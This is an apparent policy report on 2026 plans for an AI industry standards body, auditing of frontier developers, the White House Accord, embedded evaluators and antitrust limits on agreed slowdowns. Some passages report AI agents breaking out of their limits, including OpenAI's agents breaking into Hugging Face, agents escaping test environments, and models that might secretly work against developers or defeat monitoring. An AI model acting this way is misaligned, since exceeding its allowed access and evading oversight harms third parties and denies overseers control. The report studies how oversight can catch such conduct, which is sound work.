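In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US body, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful systems before public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that industry would probably have to provide most of the money needed to attract specialists and pay for computing power. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

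The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed new oversight, according to 李. Stan reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

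Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Donald Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta belongs to the Forum, so he does not object to all cooperation. According to ETV Bharat, he prefers that each company take responsibility for its own products.

Altman was willing to go ahead without the government. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that he also wants other developers to write a safety case, as OpenAI now does, before a stage of training that they expect to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that the work is safe enough to begin. The authority could make a practice like this a common rule.

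The authority's planned tasks go well beyond the Forum's. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also decide what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. The working group hasn't settled whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members want it to add to the tests the US government's CAISI already carries out.

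The companies have not explained how the authority would enforce any of this. Unlike FINRA, it would have no law requiring companies to join. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The remark is hard to dismiss because three of the Forum's four founders are planning the new authority.

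The choice of leaders could also create conflicts of interest. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent and advises CAISI, though the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject very well, but METR evaluates frontier models and might need the authority's certificate, and Christiano would be advising on rules for a company he helps to govern. The authority should bar advisers from decisions about their own organisations, and that rule will be easier to write before anyone takes the job.

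There is no good evidence that the authority had launched by early December 2026, although some online summaries describe it as formally announced. The Information reported only a plan to start at the end of the year or early in 2027, and news coverage up to 4 December doesn't mention a launch. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman were still proposing a starting point for shared standards.

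The three companies have also signed the White House Accord, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. On 3 December all six met administration officials and agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They may therefore choose their auditors before the authority has certified any. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California is creating its own register of AI auditors. An auditor may eventually have to satisfy both the authority and California.

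### Who may join

A small association is easier to run. Members can trust one another with details of an attack, and a few companies can agree on a test in weeks. But if the members are all the largest developers, they may write rules that suit themselves.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with these companies, so he also has a commercial reason to complain, but the plans partly support his objection. The working group doesn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but the authority's standards could later apply to their models if those became capable enough. Those developers might then have to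 follow rules they had no part in writing.

Businesses that use AI have different interests. Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* describes founders and investors in San Francisco who welcomed the government's hands-off policy because they expected higher profits from AI-powered defence and security systems. A company whose product runs on someone else's model can lose money if a safety rule delays the next version or if the developer hides a fault, and it would have no vote on the rule. Customers therefore have good reason to want both a say in the rules and prompt notice of incidents, even if they oppose delays.

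An association can address some of these complaints by offering two kinds of membership. Any company that develops or runs an AI model could receive basic warnings and comment on draft rules, while only companies that pass a security check would see the details of unrepaired flaws. Publishing the test methods would also let small developers prepare for an assessment without joining. The Appia Foundation, for example, plans to write open specifications that outside assessors can use to check whether a company meets existing standards, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

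### Who votes and who pays

If each member has one vote, developers decide whether to adopt the rules that would restrict them. FINRA addresses this by giving public members more board seats than industry members and reserving three of the industry seats for small firms.

The number of votes needed to pass a decision matters as much as how the seats are divided. A board of nine, for example, could have three seats each for large developers, smaller developers and independent members whom the developers don't choose.

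| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Can the three large developers block it? | Can the six developers pass it without any independent member? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | No | Yes |
| 6 of 9 | No | Yes |
| 7 of 9 | Yes | No |
| 2 of 3 in every group | Yes | No |

A two-thirds majority rule would let the developers pass anything they agree on, because they hold six of the nine seats. Requiring seven votes would let the independent members stop the developers from weakening a rule, but it would also let the three largest developers stop anyone from strengthening one. The board could avoid this by requiring five votes to tighten a rule and seven to relax it.

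That arrangement might still disadvantage smaller developers. The three large companies and two independent members could vote for a test that costs $5 million per model, a minor expense for a large company. The association can protect smaller developers by paying for the tests out of general fees.

Fees raise a similar problem. An association with five members and a budget of $200 million a year could charge each member $40 million, but that could keep small developers out. If it set fees in proportion to revenue, a company earning half of the members' total would pay $100 million, and the association couldn't easily punish a member that provides half its budget. To rely less on one member, it could limit any company's share to a quarter and keep a year's spending in reserve. Charging per test would be worse than either method, because a developer could save money by submitting fewer models.

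Some proposals would have government, rather than an association's members, decide how much risk is acceptable. In ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a regulator sets the standards after considering industry practice and independent research. California's expert group also recommends that the state set the minimum standards. An association could still draft test methods under either plan.

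### Whether to publish results

Developers are more open when they expect their answers to stay private, and a public description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But if an association publishes nothing, customers and governments can't tell whether it is strict.

An association could give members time to repair a flaw before it publishes the details, just as security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days. It could still report immediately whether each released model had passed testing, how many incidents members had reported and which members had missed a deadline. It shouldn't publish capability scores for unreleased models, because doing so could make a close race worse.

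### Fines and expulsion

Members have little reason to obey an unwelcome rule if the association can't punish them. But an expelled developer can go on training models, and it no longer has to report incidents or admit inspectors. The other members also stop receiving its warnings. An association should therefore try smaller penalties before expulsion, such as a public statement, the loss of voting rights or a fine.

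A fine has to be large to deter a frontier developer from breaking the association's rules. Figures reported from Anthropic's prospectus put its sales in the first half of 2026 at an annual rate of about $32 billion, or roughly $600 million a week. Suppose a developer of this size could gain a tenth of five weeks' sales, or about $300 million, by skipping a five-week test. If the association caught only half of such breaches, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to make cheating unprofitable. A penalty the size of FINRA's order against Robinhood would be far too small.

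An association without legal powers can't count on a member to pay a fine that large. It could ask each company for a deposit when it joins and deduct fines from that. Few companies would voluntarily deposit $600 million, so the association would also need to catch more than half of the breaches so that it could set smaller fines. The membership contract should require several months' notice to leave and let the association hold the deposit until it has closed any open case. Otherwise, a company that expects a fine could resign before the vote.

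## Checking that developers keep their commitments

An industry association can fine a member only after learning that the member broke a rule, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders have usually had to rely on what developers choose to publish.

### What public documents reveal

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that all 16 companies kept their commitments.

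The research team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

On average, the 16 companies met 53.3% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25, and Apple met the fewest, four. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models.

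Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure can't be right. No company met more than two of the three indicators, so even if the other five had all met two, the average would have been below 21%.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other signatories. Some of those other signatories do little model development, so several of the commitments barely applied to them. The gap therefore doesn't show that membership makes a company more careful.

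A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A developer may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Because nobody scored the companies before they signed, we can't tell whether the commitments changed their behavior.

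The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and sets a harder test. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

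The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

These grades depend heavily on judgement. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see where the experts disagreed. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A developer that disagrees with the institute's views could therefore lose marks without being less careful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

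OpenAI got the index's highest score for assessing risk. The month after the evidence cutoff, its agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice at first. The company had fairly earned credit for its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers, but outsiders couldn't tell from either whether it was watching its own agents.

### Four kinds of check

Outsiders can check a developer in four ways, each needing more access than the one before. The last column of the table shows whether each check could have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

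| Check | What the checker sees | Could it have caught the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published reports | What the developer decides to publish | No, because OpenAI itself didn't know at first |
| Testing a finished model | How the model responds to the tester's tasks | Unlikely. It might have shown that a model tends to overstep its task, but not that it had done so inside OpenAI |
| Auditing practices | Records, safety procedures and staff | Possibly in advance, if the auditor had checked whether agents could get out of the test environment |
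| Embedding evaluators | Training, internal use and decisions as they happen | Possibly at the time, if the evaluators had been reading the agents' logs |

Testers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the developer. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the Trump administration blocked the transfer of American models to the UK AI Security Institute and lifted the block only in autumn 2026.

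More access is of limited use without the time and staff to use it. After the break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigation still established a good deal about the attack, but a team that can't read the evidence itself shouldn't claim to have ruled anything out.

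### How much confidence an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost figures in the paper are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company hides, and differences between its documents and its practice |
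| 2: moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff from several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with the right to interview all relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
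| 4: very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, including the hardware, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Level 1 was the best available practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible then, but thought enough investment might make each possible during 2027. Two governments that distrusted each other would need level 4 to check an agreement between them.

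Cost is a weak objection to the lower levels of auditing. Anthropic sells about $600 million a week, so a $1 million audit would cost it less than 20 minutes of sales. Finding qualified auditors is harder, and developers are reluctant to show outsiders valuable secrets.

The paper's main warning is about auditors who judge a whole company by one part of it. An auditor might test a model thoroughly and conclude that the developer is safe, even though staff use a more capable model internally with weaker safeguards. Even a correct finding can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change.

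Somebody also has to check the auditors. The US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It sets standards for the accountants who audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards, and much of the non-profit's board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

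Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and would gain from more demand for audits. But the contributors are open about what cheaper audits can't find, even though an organisation trying to sell those audits would have reason to play down such limits.

### The White House Accord

The Accord that six AI companies signed with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026 has four layers of controls and audits, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that the companies and the administration met on 3 December and set dates for putting the controls and audits into practice.

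| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from getting into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
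| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee this work and receive the reports | "Aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies took on no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could openly abandon the Accord without breaking any law, though it could get into legal trouble for falsely telling investors it had complied.

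The administration and the signatories argue that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and for earning the public's trust. They also want to avoid rules that might make the United States lose its lead. A practical argument for starting this way is that the six companies agreed on dates within ten weeks, much faster than a legislature could have acted. The signatories also accepted that turning the four layers into law may make sense later. Mark Zuckerberg, who had opposed both a coordinated slowdown and an industry standards body, called the Accord a significant positive step.

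About a month after the signing, scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for a new body to set industry-wide safety standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to cut off the most advanced models from outside networks at first. TVN24 notes that the Accord has no means of enforcement.

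Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. He blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering mistakes, not on an existential danger from AI. If he is right, drastic restrictions are less justified, but there is still a good reason for audits, because auditors can find engineering mistakes more easily than deliberate fraud.

Under the December dates, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to audit against. The critics could not have known about this problem in October. The standards are also internal. If a company decides to review its agents' logs once a month, an auditor can confirm that it does so, but an agent that escapes on the second day still has weeks to cause damage. Auditors would be much more useful if they could criticise the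 standards rather than only check compliance with them.

None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings. The board will receive the report, but directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late. Sending the same report to CAISI could be an easy first step toward strengthening the Accord.

### Laws that create or require auditors

States can require outside audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does for large frontier developers, so that a company can't drop its auditor when the findings become inconvenient. This guarantees demand for auditors but doesn't ensure that they do good work.

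California's AB 1405 is the basis for the state's register of AI auditors, in which auditors enrol with a public agency and people can report auditors' misconduct. The register makes it harder for a disgraced auditor to find new clients. The law doesn't require developers to be audited, so it works best alongside one that does, like Illinois's.

California's SB 813 is closer to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries its model caused.

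That defence gives developers a strong reason to seek certification. It also makes a lenient certifier more dangerous, because a person injured by a fault the certifier missed could lose in court. A safer design would remove the defence if the developer had withheld information from the certifier or changed the model after certification. It would also let the state withdraw approval from a certifier if the models it certified kept failing.

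### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Their companies have since carried out the promise in different ways.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators will be able to watch models develop in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

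OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will assess its models under terms that OpenAI describes only as "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI concedes that this assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will monitor training runs.

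Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. The team will get unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. But OpenAI will choose which employees the team talks to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

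Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI so much control. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises come from the companies' own announcements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi is more positive about the evaluators and their planned work, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to hire them. He still concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised.

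An ordinary OpenAI employee can ask a colleague what went wrong last week, but Apollo can ask only the people OpenAI has put on a list. Apollo's work resembles level 2 on the assurance scale in its length and much of its access. OpenAI's control over interviews brings it closer to level 1, because a company that wanted to hide a problem could keep the people who know about it away from the evaluators.

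Goodfire has a different problem because it will also help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour and improve its models, so it may be judging its own work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict separation between auditing a company and advising it. OpenAI could keep Goodfire's help and ask one of the other three to check the results.

### What they may publish

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened.

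Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. The companies' concern is reasonable, since someone who has seen how a model is trained could take valuable knowledge to a rival. But the information that shows how dangerous a model is can sometimes be what a rival would want.

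Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals with this better than a simple right of approval would. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers can learn that information is missing.

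The companies have also discussed having their staff watch the evaluators at work, and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. Employees are unlikely to speak freely to evaluators while a company observer is in the room. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators depend more on a single company and prevent them from comparing one developer's precautions with another's. A shorter ban that covers only the individuals who saw the most sensitive material would have smaller drawbacks.

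### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

The funding of evaluators has become a political dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Neither company has announced a payment of that size. Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, which refers to each company's own spending rather than a contract price. Accenture describes the investment more broadly, as spending on AI safety.

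Anthropic nevertheless funds Accenture's evaluation work directly for now and hopes that governments or a shared fund will take over later, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The two companies also have an older business relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's staff to use Claude.

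Accenture helps its customers adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could damage that business. This conflict is more of a concern than the fee. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a similar conflict, because in 2000 it earned slightly more from advising Enron than from auditing it. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Even if Anthropic did pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, that would average about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of some $70 billion.

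METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine doesn't identify a grant or an amount, so readers can't judge how much METR would lose if Anthropic were displeased with it. This link is weaker than a direct payment from the company under review, but METR could still answer the objection by publishing every donor and amount, along with its rules for handling such ties.

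Evidence from pollution control suggests that audits can work better when the audited company doesn't choose or pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

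A central fund to pay auditors would be fairly easy to adopt for frontier AI. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because few organisations can do the work and some would have conflicts of interest with particular developers. An independent body could instead choose from the qualified auditors and require the developer to state a reason for rejecting one. Repeating a measurement is also harder when the model changes every few weeks, so the developer would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested.

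### Could the check have found a breach?

An audit that finds no breach is little evidence of compliance if it would have been just as likely to find none after a breach. Suppose a company's AI agents overstepped their limits in 20 of 10,000 recorded sessions. An auditor who reviews 500 sessions chosen at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the company chooses the 500 sessions, the chance could be zero.

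| Question to ask | A clean report means little if |
|---|---|
| Could two people agree on what would count as a breach? | The promise was only to have "robust" controls |
| Did the checker look where the breach would have happened? | It tested the released model, and the danger was in internal use |
| Does the result still apply? | The developer has changed the model or its safeguards since |
| Who chose the records, models and staff? | The developer did |
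| Did the checker have enough time and skilled people? | It had a few days, or relied on summaries it couldn't verify |
| Could the checker afford to report bad news? | It would lose its main client, its access or a related business |
| Could anyone outside the company learn of the breach? | The developer can stop publication, and no regulator gets the full report |

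## Agreeing to slow down without breaking competition law

Embedded evaluators could tell frontier developers whether their rivals were keeping to an agreed pace, but the agreement itself might be illegal in the United States. US competition law, known as antitrust law, generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, and a promise to build AI more slowly can look like a promise to produce less.

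### The pacing proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement that ended with a call for the option to slow down or pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under its conditions, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause, and who would decide.

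The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. In August Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of the idea would slow only the very best models and not restrict developers that were catching up, according to a copy of his post kept by The Code. This partly answers the charge that pacing protects the leaders, because smaller rivals could close the gap, but it also gives a leading company a good reason not to take part.

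In his essay of 12 September, Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan, though he didn't insist on the order. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve, with government support where the law made that necessary. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

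The second step creates the legal problem. The law firm Holland & Knight describes several forms this step could take. Companies could agree that a model able to exploit software flaws by itself must pass certain safety checks before anyone develops it further. They could also agree to limit the computing power used for training, how they structure training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, Amodei proposed putting speed limits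 into law but still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

### Who agreed and who objected

In September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's call to slow down, but they may not have meant the same thing by it. Musk expected research to continue at much the same speed, while companies might keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight.

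Zuckerberg trusted developers to be careful in their own interest, but Donald Trump doubted the danger and the motives of those warning about it. On 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he described the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

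Some people who take the danger seriously also distrust the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it down, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

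The fear of losing the lead to China is harder to answer. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, each month of delay by American companies would shorten the American lead by a month. Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the extra year or two he hopes for could erase it. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to protect American models better against theft and copying, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Alberto is less worried, because he thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead.

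These restrictions make the third step of Amodei's plan harder, because a Chinese developer has little reason to slow down under an agreement that is also meant to keep it behind. The Chinese newspaper China Daily compared his proposal to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

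### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the company's August dates. Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's second training pause in September.

| Developer | What it held back | How long |
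|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months, February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer for the training environments |
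| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced in September |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, announced in November |

These decisions show that a developer can stop some work even when its rivals have promised nothing. Most followed an incident or a worrying test result, when carrying on could have harmed the company itself. The pauses lasted weeks or a few months, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence of restraint without an immediate trigger, though outsiders can't check the original schedule.

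An earlier appeal for a longer pause had no such effect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands signed its letter, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. He attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company would change who was in the lead but would not create the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing.

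### How US law judges an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court reviewing a slowdown would first ask whether the companies had agreed to it. A company that slows down for its own reasons doesn't break section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour alone is not enough to support a lawsuit.

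An agreement need not be a signed contract. For example, OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful competitor comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to accept its help. That acceptance could turn OpenAI's own decision into an agreement between the two companies.

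If there is an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Courts condemn some agreements as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. These include most agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A joint slowdown risks falling into the first category because the companies would be agreeing to develop or release less than they otherwise would. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid more, although the lawyers argued that higher fees would give defendants better representation.

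The companies could argue that judges have too little experience with AI safety agreements to condemn them automatically. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sport can't exist unless competing teams agree on some rules. But it still struck the limits down, and AI developers can sell their products without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

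Even under the rule of reason, a judge might refuse to count safety as a benefit. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), reasoning that Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition was good for the public, and an industry couldn't overrule that decision. Developers would have a better chance if they could prove that their agreement gave customers a better product, since courts accept improvements in quality as a benefit.

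Bad engineering mainly hurts people who use the building or bridge, while an AI catastrophe could hurt people who never bought anything from a developer. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers for that reason, but a company's lawyers can't be sure of it.

A joint slowdown becomes easier to challenge under competition law as it becomes more effective. Developers are more likely to keep to an agreed pace if cheating is easy to detect and is punished. But written commitments, inspections and penalties also give a court clear proof of what the companies agreed.

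### What the research law covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives some protection to companies that work together. Congress passed the original in 1984 because it feared that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging joint research. The current law covers contracts for joint research, testing, production and the exchange of research results, among other things. Courts must judge these contracts under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a plaintiff who wins can collect only its actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount.

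Developers could use the NCRPA to design safety tests together or study why AI agents disobey instructions. They probably couldn't use it to agree on a slowdown, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their products, and most agreements that restrict their other research. Felstead proposes an amendment to cover safety pauses that have a specific trigger and a time limit and are open to outside review.

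### One safety aim, drafted four ways

Suppose three developers worry that their next models will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and they want safeguards ready first. They could write that aim down in at least four ways.

| Draft | Specimen wording | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | "Our company will not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations until our safeguards pass our own test." | Low |
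| Shared threat data | "We will tell one another about attacks and escapes within 24 hours, but not about prices, release dates or training plans." | Low |
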